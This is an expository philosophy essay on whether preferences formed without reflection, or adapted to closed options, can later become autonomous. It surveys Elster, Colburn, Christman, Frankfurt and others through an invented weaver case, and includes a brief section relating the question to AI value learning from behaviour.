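# Can preferences formed without reflection become autonomous later? Theories of autonomy and the learning of human values from behaviour

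## Preferences, adaptation and autonomy: the basic ideas

People acquire many of their preferences without choosing them. A child comes to like the food, the songs and the kind of work she grows up with. Years later she may examine one of these preferences and decide to keep it. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the preference her own. Some hold that it does, however the preference began. Others think that a bad origin can permanently prevent it, or that she must also still be able to drop the preference. Still others focus less on the preference's history than on what it is for and the circumstances in which she holds it. The dispute belongs to the theory of autonomy, the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with self-government.

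### Preferences and options

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", which shows that a preference compares options and belongs to someone, whether or not X is in fact better. Desires and values aren't explicitly comparative, but the word can cover them too, since someone who wants tea will normally rank having tea above going without.

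A person's option set is the set of alternatives open to her when she chooses. Her preferences can extend well beyond it. People prefer some lottery prizes to others, though they can't choose which one is drawn, and a clerk may prefer the life of a concert pianist to his own with no prospect of ever leading it.

Preferences also change. The same entry gives several reasons to think that the rankings themselves change, although one could try to explain every apparent change as a change of belief (she has merely learned that the hours are long). One reason is that appetites shift with blood sugar and hormones. Another is that social scientists have successfully explained changes in behaviour by supposing that parents, habit and imitation shape what people want.

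### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach a bunch of grapes and says they are sour anyway. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, online edition 2016), used the fable as his model for what he called "adaptive preferences". Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, distinguishes these preferences by what explains them. The fox's new preference comes from his belief that the grapes are unavailable, not from the merits of whatever he can still eat.

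The fox acquires a false belief about the grapes and loses his wish to eat them. Only the loss of the wish is a change of preference, and he could have stopped wanting grapes while still believing, correctly, that these were ripe.

An adaptive preference is therefore a preference that someone forms or changes because some options are, or seem, out of reach. The definition includes "seem" because a fox who had overlooked a ladder would adapt in the same way. It includes "forms" because a person who grows up where there are no grapes may never come to want any, and so has no earlier wish to lose. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, extends the term in this way and argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Used like this, the term describes how a preference arose and leaves open whether anything is wrong with it. Other writers use the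 term to discredit preferences. Begon discusses theorists of justice who set aside the reported contentment of badly treated people as merely adaptive, and she traces some of the criticism of that practice to an ambiguity between two uses of the term.

Elster himself was interested in utilitarianism, which judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. Suppose an authority hands out grapes and gives the fox none. By the utilitarian measure, the fox loses nothing, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks they are sour because he was convinced he would get none. The authority is defending its arrangement by citing a preference that the arrangement produced, and Elster doubts that such a preference can justify it.

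### What it is for a preference to be autonomous

To be autonomous is to govern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates this from freedom. Freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, and autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are her own to begin with. (A prisoner can want to leave quite autonomously.)

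Philosophers apply the word "autonomous" both to whole persons and to single traits, motives or values. The entry's example is the addicted smoker, who is an autonomous person in general but cannot control this one habit. The question about later reflection concerns single preferences. A preference is autonomous if it is the person's own in the sense relevant to self-government, whatever may be true of the rest of her life.

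Whether a preference is autonomous affects its standing, meaning how much reason others have to defer to it or to count it as part of what the person wants. A doctor normally has to accept a patient's refusal of an operation, even if he thinks her foolish, but he has much less reason to if he learns that a hypnotist planted the refusal the night before. Autonomy here protects against paternalism, which is interference with someone for her own good. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher David Enoch, on which choices that fall short of full autonomy lack the usual protection against interference by others.

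A preference can be flawed in its rationality as well as in its autonomy. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch grants that adaptive preferences have a flaw of rationality, but doubts that this flaw matters morally or politically, because people are entitled to plenty of slightly irrational preferences. For Enoch, what matters is whether the preference also has a flaw of autonomy.

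A standard for autonomy that hardly any ordinary preference could meet would leave others free to overrule people about nearly everything. Colburn suggests that most preferences may well form unconsciously, and the Stanford entry on autonomy requires any plausible account of basic autonomy to count most adults as autonomous.

### Four features that writers often run together

Writers who distrust a preference usually have in mind a bad case, which tends to have several things wrong with it at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts one from Martha Nussbaum, about poor working women in India who stay with husbands who beat them. One of the women, Vasanti, saw the violence as painful and bad, but as something that women have to put up with. A woman in that position may never have considered leaving, may have had nowhere to go, and may not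 see how far long habit has shaped what she expects. She also comes to harm. Each of these four features can occur without the others.

Colburn describes a gifted geneticist, also a gifted pianist, who goes into cancer research without ever consciously weighing it against music. Both pursuits were open to her, nobody manipulated her, and curing cancer is a worthwhile goal. The only possible objection to her preference is that it is unreflective, meaning that she acquired it without considering alternatives to its object. Colburn does not count this against it, because she knew what else she could have done and might have explained why she went into research if anyone had asked.

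Now take someone who is perpetually hungry, knows that her means are limited, and sets about training herself to enjoy cheap food so that she can eat more of it. This is Colburn's example too. Closed options explain her new taste, which makes it adaptive. Yet she considered her situation with some care, the process was her own doing from start to finish, and the taste does her good. (Elster's term for this conscious shaping of one's wants to fit what is possible is "character planning".)

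Colburn illustrates a hidden process with Roger Crisp's story of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People who came in with no wish for ice cream want some at the interval. Suppose one of them compares ice cream with popcorn before she buys. She has other options, she considers them, and the ice cream will not hurt her, but she cannot tell why it appeals to her so much. Colburn calls this covert influence, where a preference has a cause that could not explain it if the person were aware of that cause. Simply being unaware of a cause is far more common and usually unproblematic. People rarely make themselves hungry on purpose, for example, but someone who learns that low blood sugar is causing her hunger is still hungry for that reason.

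A preference can also be harmful without being adaptive or unreflective. A mountaineer with money and many other hobbies may know the death rate on a peak, think about it for a year, and still want to climb. The examples in the literature are harder because they concern practices whose harmfulness is disputed. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men, but they also name benefits, including a superior standing among other Muslim women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives distinguishes such cases from adaptation, since women can take up these practices knowingly. But a woman with little schooling and no income of her own has few ways out, so her lack of options may partly explain her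 preference even if she sees her situation clearly.

The fox cannot reach the grapes, and he is unaware of the process that changes his preference. He had certainly thought about the grapes, and it is not obvious that the change harms him. La Fontaine ends his retelling of the fable by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

It is useful to distinguish these features because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A higher income would help the hungry woman but make no difference to the cinema audience. An honest notice in the foyer might help the audience but would tell the mountaineer nothing new. Later reflection seems to be a remedy for thoughtlessness in particular, since it involves considering alternatives that were not considered earlier. It is much less obvious that reflection can make up for options that were closed, or uncover a cause that works only while it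 goes unnoticed.

### The word "procedural"

In the literature on autonomy, a "procedural" theory is neutral about content, so any preference, even one for a subservient life, can be autonomous if it meets the theory's test. Despite the name, the test need not concern how the preference was formed. "Substantive" theories, by contrast, build values into autonomy itself. The Stanford entry on feminist perspectives therefore classes both Harry Frankfurt's and John Christman's theories as procedural, although Frankfurt asks whether a person now wholeheartedly identifies with her desire, while Christman asks how she would respond to the history of how she came to have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise puts "content-neutral or procedural accounts" into a single class.

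That grouping is useful in arguments about content but not in arguments about origins, because it puts views that disagree about origins in the same group. For those arguments, it is more useful to distinguish formation views from reflection views. On a formation view, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how it arose. On a reflection view, a preference is autonomous if the person endorses it, or would endorse it, on reflection, whatever its origin.

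### The case of Ines

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Ines grows up among weavers. She learns to weave from an aunt, likes it, and at sixteen takes it up as her work without considering any other. Teaching was never open to her, because the nearest training college was several days' travel away and cost more than her family had.

Nobody hid anything from Ines, and weaving does her no harm. Her preference is unreflective, and it is harder to say whether it is also adaptive. Teaching was closed to her, but her preference is adaptive only if she prefers weaving *because* teaching was closed. Perhaps she took to weaving the way a banker's daughter who could attend any college in the country might take to banking.

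In variant A of her later life, she never reflects on her work and weaves contentedly into old age. In variant B, a college opens nearby when she is thirty-five, and she seriously considers becoming a teacher. She spends some weeks helping in a classroom, asks the teachers what they dislike about the job, works out the money, and decides to keep weaving. In variant C, she also considers the college and keeps weaving, but she judges weaving and teaching by standards that the same upbringing gave her. Suppose she believes that honest work leaves behind something you can hold in your hands, because everyone who raised her believed it, and teaching can't meet that standard.

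In B, the preference for weaving seems to have become Ines's own. If so, the reason cannot be how she first acquired it, since A has exactly the same beginning. Variant C casts doubt on this judgment, because there too she has examined her preference and endorsed it. However, it seems right that every standard comes from somewhere, and that Ines did not invent hers in B either. B and C therefore differ by degree, in how much her verdict depends on the upbringing she is supposed to be reviewing.

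### Learning values from choices

AI researchers meet a version of this problem when they build systems meant to act on what people want. Value learning means inferring what people want or value from their choices, feedback or statements. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function, a numerical scoring of outcomes, under which the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A program fits a reward function that gives those outputs higher scores, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most common assumption behind such inferences, which is that people choose in line with their preferences,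 but noisily. The probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option (at zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she errs less). If weaving is worth 2 to Ines, teaching is worth 1 and β is 1, she should choose weaving about 73% of the time. The program works backwards from the choices to the scores. The scores don't show how she came by her preferences, and her behaviour at the loom is much the same in all three variants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that methods of this kind treat preferences as static, and as basic when in fact people construct them from reasons and values. The origin of a preference might matter here for the same reason that it mattered with the fox. Suppose that a system infers from Ines's choices that she prefers weaving, and so never shows her a notice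 about the new college. Its designers would then be keeping an option from her on the basis of a preference that she may have only because she previously lacked that option.

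## Views on which the way a preference was formed decides

Two women could have identical minds, with the same beliefs, desires, powers of self-control and love of weaving, but different pasts. One might have grown up among weavers, while the other wanted to go to sea until neurologists implanted the weaver's whole outlook in her against her will. It seems natural to say that only the first woman's love of weaving is her own. If that is right, the reason must lie in how the women came to have their minds, since the minds themselves are the same. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls cases like this "psychological twins" and thinks they may be the most compelling reason for including a person's past in a theory of autonomy.

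This is a problem for the view that present endorsement settles whether a preference is autonomous. Both women would give the same answer, for the same reasons, if asked whether they stand by their work. Requiring a more wholehearted endorsement, or one that fits better with their other values, doesn't help, because the twins will always pass or fail together. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman 1991) adds that coherence over a whole life isn't enough either, because someone whom brainwashers have conditioned severely enough will go on building her life the way they intended unless somebody interferes. Cyr describes a parallel objection in the debate over free will, about a criminal recently brainwashed into thinking that a terrible deed was the best thing to do.

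Weimer considers two replies from philosophers who look only at the present mind. David Shoemaker suggests that the implanted twin lacks the capacity to critically reflect on the values the neurologists gave her and change them. Weimer answers that the neurologists needn't remove that capacity. They could make the new values so central that she judges the rest of her life by them and rarely questions them. The reply also has a simpler problem. If the minds really are alike, the ordinary weaver lacks whatever her twin lacks, so neither is autonomous.

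Frankfurt, at least in discussing free action, seems to take the other option and deny that there is a difference to explain. This is consistent, and perhaps less outrageous than it sounds. Some of the horror in the story comes from what the neurologists did to the would-be sailor, and one can feel that horror and still wonder whether the woman who now weaves governs herself any less than her twin does. Many philosophers still find the denial unacceptable. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, cites several who hold that autonomy depends on the absence of certain kinds of manipulation in a person's past.

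If the twins differ, history matters, but it need not be all that matters. Weimer himself thinks that a person also needs control over the preference now. The case also does little to show which histories are bad. Implantation by neurologists is easy to judge, but the fox with his sour grapes is harder because nobody did anything to him.

### Elster's residual definition

Elster claimed in *Sour Grapes* that adaptation damages the fox's autonomy as well as his rationality, but Colburn finds it surprisingly difficult to say what Elster meant by autonomy. Elster contrasts "thin" rationality, which requires only that a person's mental states be consistent, with a more demanding "substantive" kind. Beliefs are substantively rational when they rest on the available evidence, and desires are when they are autonomous. Autonomy is therefore supposed to play the same role for desires that good judgement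 plays for beliefs.

To explain what makes a desire autonomous, Elster considers pointing to people who seem to be in control of how their desires form, or defining autonomous desires as those a person has deliberately chosen, acquired or modified. Neither approach satisfies him. He ends up treating autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning whatever desires remain after removing those formed by any of a short list of irrational mechanisms, including adaptation.

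Colburn objects that this is circular. Adaptation is on the list because it undermines autonomy, and autonomy is what people have when nothing on the list has shaped their desires. A doctor could similarly define health as the absence of every disease in a handbook, but couldn't use that definition to decide whether a newly discovered condition belonged in the handbook. Colburn allows that one might work backwards from uncontroversially bad mechanisms to an account of autonomy, but only if one can first say what is bad about them. And adaptation isn't uncontroversially bad, as La Fontaine's sympathy for the fox suggests.

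### Adaptation and character planning

The lack of a definition becomes a practical problem when Elster turns to character planning, the conscious shaping of one's wants to fit what is possible. He approves of it, or at least doesn't object to it for the reason he objects to adaptation. Yet it looks very similar to adaptation. The fox and the hungry woman who trains herself to enjoy cheap food both start with limited options and end up with preferences that suit those options.

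Elster notes that adaptation and planning tend to differ in two ways. Adaptation often makes a person give up more than her circumstances require, while planning can fit her wants exactly to what is possible. Adaptation also usually works by lowering her opinion of what she can't have, and planning by raising her opinion of what she can have. Colburn takes these as descriptions rather than definitions, which seems right, since a fox who lowered his opinion of the grapes by exactly the necessary amount would still be adapting. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from planning in three other ways that could be meant as definitions, but Colburn argues that all three draw the distinction in the wrong place.

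Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process", whereas people who plan their own characters use conscious strategies. Colburn replies that planning has causes too, since planners are subject to the same physical laws as everyone else. Having causes also doesn't make a preference defective. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) gives the example of someone who hears Handel and wants to hear more, partly because of what sound waves do to her nerves. Narrowing the complaint to causes that come from other people doesn't solve the problem. Her taste would then count as defective if a friend had lent her the Handel hoping to get her hooked, though this wouldn't make it any worse, and an addiction she acquired entirely by herself would count as fine.

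Elster also describes adaptation as something that happens without the person's awareness. This criterion is closer to right, but many unobjectionable preferences also form unconsciously. For example, people rarely make themselves sleepy on purpose at the end of the day, so if autonomy required conscious formation, their preference for going to bed would almost never be autonomous.

Finally, Elster writes that drives shape preferences in adaptation, while meta-preferences shape them in character planning. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as the wish to care less about money. Colburn thinks this the most promising of the three distinctions, because it would let Elster borrow Gerald Dworkin's theory that autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept or change them in light of one's meta-preferences. But a case of Marilyn Friedman's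 raises a problem. A woman has been brought up to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also doesn't want to have such disobedient preferences, so she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. Because a meta-preference shaped her preference, the proposed definition counts this as character planning. Colburn points out that the meta-preference might itself be a response to how little her society offers an independent-minded woman. In that case she adapted in forming the meta-preference, yet the definition rules out adaptation here whatever the facts are.

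The hungry woman poses the opposite difficulty. Her hunger is clearly a drive, and it is why she sets out to learn to like cheap food, but she is the standard example of someone who plans.

### Colburn's repair

Colburn starts afresh with a positive definition, on which an autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives in accordance with that decision. The question about preferences concerns the deciding rather than how well she lives by her decision, and Colburn sets two conditions on deciding for oneself.

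The endorsement condition requires that a person be disposed to judge certain things valuable if she reflected on what to pursue, but she doesn't have to actually reflect. The geneticist who never weighed cancer research against the piano can meet the condition, because her conduct shows a tacit judgement. Colburn wants to avoid overvaluing reflection, which he thinks matters mainly because it shows how a person relates to her commitments.

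The independence condition requires that a person's reflection, actual or hypothetical, be free of factors that limit how far she is deciding for herself. Colburn admits that this is vague as it stands. Gerald Dworkin had already asked for a principled way to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties, such as hypnosis, from those that improve them, and had conceded that he had no general account. Colburn offers a partial account, on which commitments lack independence when they result from covert influence.

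His definition from 2015 is the more exact. A preference has a covert explanation if three things hold:

- Some set of true propositions, together with general laws of psychology or physics, necessitates the preference.
- The person does not believe that set of propositions.
- She could not come to believe them while they still necessitated the preference.

The third clause is by far the most important, because nobody knows everything that led them to want something. A person might wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis and not know why. Perhaps he saw a photograph a few days ago. If someone reminded him of it, he could accept that it must be the cause and go on wanting to climb for exactly that reason. He was unaware of the cause only by accident. But when a cult leader hypnotises a man into wanting to hand over all his money and into remaining ignorant of the hypnosis, the concealment is part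 of the process that formed the desire.

The fox fits the definition even though nobody has hidden anything from him, because he can't believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that their height is his only reason for thinking so. Once he knows, one of three things will happen. He may lose the new preference. He may keep it for some other reason, in which case the old explanation no longer applies. Or he may be unable to get rid of it and come to regard it as an unwanted compulsion. Colburn says the same of the cinema audience with its craving for ice cream.

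Colburn argues that how a preference was formed matters to self-government because it affects who has authority to explain a person's wants. If a man says that he practises the piano because piano music is worth playing well, an observer explaining his practising would normally repeat that reason. An observer explaining why the cult member is giving the money away ignores the reasons he gives, so his own view of what is worth doing plays no part in the explanation.

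This account draws Elster's contrast as he intended. Character planning is never covert, because a person knows that she is doing it, whereas adaptation like the fox's is always covert. Colburn adds in a footnote that someone who fails to change her own tastes might hire an expert to change them by covert techniques. The decision that matters would still not be covert, because she would knowingly choose to have her tastes changed.

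The account is less secure outside the vivid cases. One of Colburn's examples is a working-class student who says that there's no point in learning for its own sake, while his teachers trace his attitude to his parents' lack of ambition. The two explanations differ, but Colburn's definition also requires that the student *couldn't* hear the teachers' explanation, agree with it, and carry on as before. Some students could, because "My family never saw the use of it, and neither do I" is a stable position. Whether the influence was covert therefore depends on how this student would respond to the teachers' explanation. Colburn accepts something close to this in his discussion of the cinema, where he allows that a subliminal advertisement might not undermine the preference for some unusual people.

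### Bruckner's reply

Bruckner (2011) argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn never shows that anything is wrong with preferences that arise in this way. Part of the criticism is that, in discussing people who discover the cause of a preference and keep it, Colburn may confuse what caused the preference with what justifies it. Bruckner also thinks Colburn ignores the difference between explaining how someone came to have a preference and explaining why she still has it.

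Suppose a man's wish to learn Welsh began when a flatmate secretly played recordings at night. He now says he wants to learn it because his grandchildren speak it, which they do. When he finds out about the recordings, he is annoyed with the flatmate but carries on with his lessons. Colburn would have to say that the explanation of his preference has changed. But the discovery cannot change how the wish began, and his justification was sound throughout. At most, the discovery changed what sustains the wish, and it may not have done even that if the grandchildren were already reason enough.

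Bruckner is surely right that a preference with a covert cause can be a sensible one to have. The fox is a misleading model because he has no good reason left for his preference once he learns why he thought the grapes sour. Colburn can still reply, but with a narrower claim than his original one. If the recordings would have made the man want to learn Welsh even if he had no grandchildren, then before the discovery he had a good reason for his preference, but the preference didn't depend on it. That looks like a defect of autonomy rather than of rationality, a distinction Enoch also insists on. If the grandchildren would have been enough by themselves, it is hard to see what remains of Colburn's objection.

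Bruckner considers an obvious fix, counting a covertly caused preference as defective only if the person would repudiate it on learning the cause, and reports signs that Colburn is sympathetic. This handles the case of the Welsh learner well, but the origin of a preference then no longer decides anything by itself, because the verdict depends on how the person would respond to discovering it. Bruckner himself, amending his earlier defence of adaptive preferences, holds that the relevant reflection must cover both the content of a preference and the process that formed it.

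The psychological twins show how hard that consequence is to accept. Suppose someone tells the implanted weaver about the neurologists. She thinks it over and says she is grateful, because weaving is beautiful and a life at sea would have been cold and dangerous. The neurologists implanted those reasons too. She still loves weaving, and the implant still explains why, even though she now knows about it. So the influence was not covert by Colburn's definition, and she doesn't repudiate its result. In 2011 Colburn left open whether something besides covert influence might undermine independence, which would let him exclude her preference. But in 2015, writing about authenticity, he counts every preference without a covert explanation as authentic, and that includes hers.

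### Christman's conditions of 1991

Christman had seen a version of this problem in Robert Young's view that a desire is autonomous if the person's identification with it would survive learning where it came from. Conditioning could be so fierce, Christman wrote, that it controls her identification even after she knows. His own model therefore asks about the time when the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

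- she did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- her lack of resistance did not (or would not) come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- the self-reflection involved is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

"Desire" here covers values and motives in general. For minimal rationality, Christman requires that a person's beliefs contain no manifest inconsistencies and that her desires be transitive. If she prefers weaving to farming and farming to fishing, for example, she must also prefer weaving to fishing. He doesn't expect her to have ranked everything she might want, because hardly anyone has.

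The implanted weaver fails the first condition because she resisted the change, however she feels about it now. The neurologists could not avoid this result by first implanting a wish to welcome the change, because the same test applies to that wish, and the would-be sailor would have resisted it too. She could resist because she already had an outlook from which to object. A small child has no earlier outlook from which to resist her upbringing, so she meets the first condition very easily, and whether her preferences count as autonomous then depends largely on which features of an upbringing count as inhibiting reflection.

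Christman defends the model's focus on the person's own response by arguing that, for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to come about in that way. Colburn's client who hires the expert in covert techniques is an example. Colburn and Christman agree about her, Colburn because her decision was open and Christman because she consented to the process.

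Colburn objects that even if the model sorts every case correctly, it doesn't explain why it should matter that someone wouldn't have resisted. Replying that such a history is simply valuable would treat a means as an end. He suggests instead that history matters because it affects whether people are transparent to themselves. His objection has some force against the rationality condition, but much less against the condition about resistance. That condition is fairly obviously connected with self-government, since what others do to a person over her objections is not her own doing.

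A different difficulty is that the 1991 conditions concern only the past. Weimer explains that a desire that met them while it was developing would remain autonomous for as long as it existed. Mele attacked the model on this ground with the case of a researcher who deliberately makes herself an addict. Mele also notes that Christman, in correspondence, wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well. By 1993 this had become a fourth condition, which rules out manifest conflicts of desire that significantly affect what the person does. Christman later gave up the purely historical approach and asked instead how a person would respond now to the history of her desire.

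### Deliberation without a conscious choice

None of these accounts requires a person's powers of thought to play any part in forming a preference. Colburn asks that nothing covert explain the preference, and Christman that the person wouldn't have objected to its formation. The deliberative account, a more demanding formation view, identifies the governing self with the capacity to deliberate, which includes the abilities to identify alternatives and to predict and assess their consequences. On this account, a preference is the person's own if those abilities played a meaningful part in forming it.

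This does not require a moment of decision. Someone choosing where to live might get a sense of three towns, notice what each would mean for her work and her friends, and then drift towards one without ever picking it, though her abilities guided the drift. The geneticist might well meet the condition in the same way, if her grasp of what a concert career would involve had some influence on her path into genetics.

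On this account, deliberation counts only if it concerns whether to hold the preference at all. The implanted weaver can reflect at length on the pleasures of weaving or on which loom to buy, and so could someone who has just been brainwashed, but that isn't enough. Deliberating about whether to hold a preference requires an alternative that the person can seriously consider holding instead, and whether she has one depends on her circumstances. A girl who has heard of teachers but can't imagine becoming one lacks such an alternative.

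### Ines at sixteen

Ines took up weaving at sixteen without considering other work, and the teachers' college was out of her reach. On Elster's view, whether her preference for weaving is autonomous depends on whether she formed it because she couldn't attend the college. If she would have taken to weaving anyway, no mechanism on his list applies and her preference is autonomous by default. If she lost an interest in teaching because she couldn't become a teacher, her preference isn't autonomous, and she is like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

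Colburn's test gives a similar result for a different reason. Ines's failure to reflect doesn't count against her, since the endorsement condition depends only on how she would judge weaving if she did reflect, and she would presumably judge it well worth doing. Her conduct is weaker evidence of a tacit judgement than the geneticist's, because the geneticist knew she had alternatives and Ines had hardly thought about hers, but the condition concerns the disposition, not the evidence for it. Ines also meets the independence condition, because "my aunt taught me and I liked it" can still explain her preference when she knows that it does. She would fail only if, for example, she thought teaching dull just because she couldn't train for it, and could not go on thinking so once she saw this.

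She also meets Christman's original conditions, provided that nothing in her upbringing inhibited reflection. If she had noticed at fourteen that she was growing fond of the loom, she probably would not have tried to stop it.

The deliberative account is the exception. In the story, Ines identified no alternatives and assessed no consequences, so the relevant abilities played no part in forming her preference. If she had picked up what farming and shopkeeping were like from watching her neighbours, and this had helped lead her to weaving, she could meet the account's requirements without ever having stopped to choose. Even then, she could not have seriously considered teaching.

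These verdicts affect what her reflection at thirty-five could achieve. If her preference was already autonomous at sixteen, the weeks in the classroom in variant B may confirm it or make her more confident of it, but they can't make it her own. For Colburn, the borrowed standard in variant C isn't necessarily a problem either. Ines believes that honest work leaves something you can hold, and she believes it because the people who raised her did. She may be able to know this and still trust their judgement. But if she could keep the belief only while she thought it was a plain truth that owed nothing to them, its explanation would be covert, and her verdict on teaching, which relies on the belief, would be flawed too.

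On the deliberative account, the way Ines formed her preference for weaving was defective, and the account's defenders have to decide whether later reflection can repair the defect. If they hold that only the original formation counts, nothing she does at thirty-five can make weaving her own. That seems harsh, and it also seems to misdescribe her. In B she has a real alternative, looks into what each life would involve, and could decide to become a teacher. She is now using the abilities that the account required her to use at sixteen, and they will determine whether she keeps the preference, so it is natural to say that she forms it a second time.

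## Views on which later reflection can make a preference autonomous

If Ines forms her preference for weaving again at thirty-five, how she formed it at sixteen may hardly matter. Reflection views start from this idea. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives a common version, on which a person's desires and values are her own when she identifies with them, or endorses them, as a result of critical reflection. On this version, neither her childhood nor the distance to the nearest college affects whether they are her own.

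### Frankfurt on wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known version in a 1971 paper on free will. He called ordinary wants, such as the wish for a drink, first-order desires. His second-order desires, such as the wish to be less fond of drink, are what Elster called meta-preferences.

Someone with a second-order desire wants to have a particular desire, but may not want to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of his view, recounts his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and might like to feel a craving for the drug so as to understand her patients, but doesn't want to act on it. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt says that she has a second-order volition. He thinks a creature without such volitions isn't a person, and he calls it a "wanton". A wanton can have conflicting desires but has no preference about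 which of them moves it to act.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Both desires are in his mind, and the craving is alien only because he has sided against it.

On this account, an unreflective preference can become a person's own without anyone looking into its history. At sixteen, Ines likes weaving and has no opinion about liking it. If at thirty-five she wants her love of weaving to decide how she spends her days, she has endorsed it. Her endorsement need not change what she does. Frankfurt's willing addict, for example, is glad of his craving but would take the drug even if he weren't. Scanlon explains that this man acts freely and is responsible for what he does, yet lacks free will in Frankfurt's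 sense, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

Second-order attitudes can also form without reflection. Ines might want to be someone who loves weaving only because her aunt admired such people. If an unexamined preference isn't yet hers, it is hard to see how an equally unexamined attitude towards it could make it hers, and moving up to a third-order attitude only raises the question again. Frankfurt's early answer was that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. Gary Watson called this arbitrary, since "decisive" might mean only that she refuses to go any higher. Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In later papers, Frankfurt relied on wholeheartedness, which leaves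 no room for serious ambivalence. Peeters credits Frankfurt's attempts with stopping the regress, but not with explaining what makes someone a person. Colburn objects, more basically, that the hierarchy never explains why higher-order attitudes should have authority over lower ones.

### Dworkin's two definitions

Gerald Dworkin keeps the hierarchy but puts conditions on the reflection. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he holds that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her, and that this identification must itself meet procedural constraints, which hypnosis, for example, would violate. How she came to her judgement therefore matters to Dworkin, but the preference itself can have almost any origin as long as she judges it with her faculties intact.

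Dworkin's later definition, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), makes autonomy a capacity for such reflection. People keep their capacities when they aren't using them, just as a sleeping pianist still knows how to play. Someone could therefore be autonomous while having many preferences that she has never accepted or rejected. The definition helps identify who is autonomous, but it doesn't settle whether a preference is autonomous when its owner could examine it and hasn't.

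### The person's own appraisal

Bruckner's 2009 defence of adaptive preferences also relies on the person's judgement, although he defends the preferences' rationality and worth, not their autonomy. He starts from the view that ordinary preferences give people reasons to act unless something outweighs them, even though these preferences constantly respond to past choices. Because ordinary preferences are sensitive in this way, he argues that adaptive preferences should be presumed rational. A critic then has to find something wrong with a particular adaptive preference beyond its fit with the available options. For Bruckner, the person's own appraisal separates good cases from bad.

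Suppose a runner ruins her knee, takes up swimming, and comes to prefer it. She would never have tried swimming without the injury. Bruckner can treat her preference as rational if she reflects on swimming and finds it worthwhile. But if she decides that she only talked herself into it because she couldn't bear to think about running, she doesn't endorse the preference, and Bruckner can't defend it as rational on that basis.

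Bruckner rejects the view that a person's talents set a standard which her preferences can fail to meet. On that view, someone who keeps her aspirations very low to avoid frustration wastes her life, however warmly she approves of them. But he admits that the idea of reflective endorsement needs more work. Someone could reflect and still endorse plainly inconsistent preferences, but requiring her to have full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

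Bruckner gives second-order preferences no special role in this kind of rationality, and here he seems closer than Frankfurt to how people think. In variant B, Ines appraises her preference for weaving by considering the pupils, the hours and the money, while hardly thinking about her desires.

His argument doesn't transfer directly to autonomy. The swimmer may have good reason to swim, but if somebody had implanted her enthusiasm, we could still ask whether it was her own. Bruckner later said that the reflection must also cover how the preference arose, which brings him close to Christman's revised view.

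### Christman's test of alienation

Christman's later test is whether a person would feel alienated from a preference if she reflected on it in light of how she came to have it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he imagines a revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of her kidnapping and torture. If she remains devoted to the cause only because of that ordeal, and would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question even before she remembers anything.

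Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the full definition that Christman reached in 2009. A person is autonomous with respect to one of her basic values or commitments if:

- she is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of it;
- she has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
- if she reflected on it at length, under a variety of conditions and in light of the process that produced it, she would not be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it could have no place in an acceptable story of her life;
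- nothing distorts the reflection that the third condition imagines.

Alienation here means experiencing the trait as a constraint from outside and wanting to get rid of it. Mild regret doesn't count. Christman thinks "ironic acceptance" of one's inner tensions may even be healthy, and he considers it more realistic than wholeheartedness.

The question is also whether she would reject the preference itself, not its history. Someone can think her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out, so a poor beginning doesn't permanently disqualify a preference. The distorting factors include drugs, intimidation, and an education that severely limited a person's chances to raise questions.

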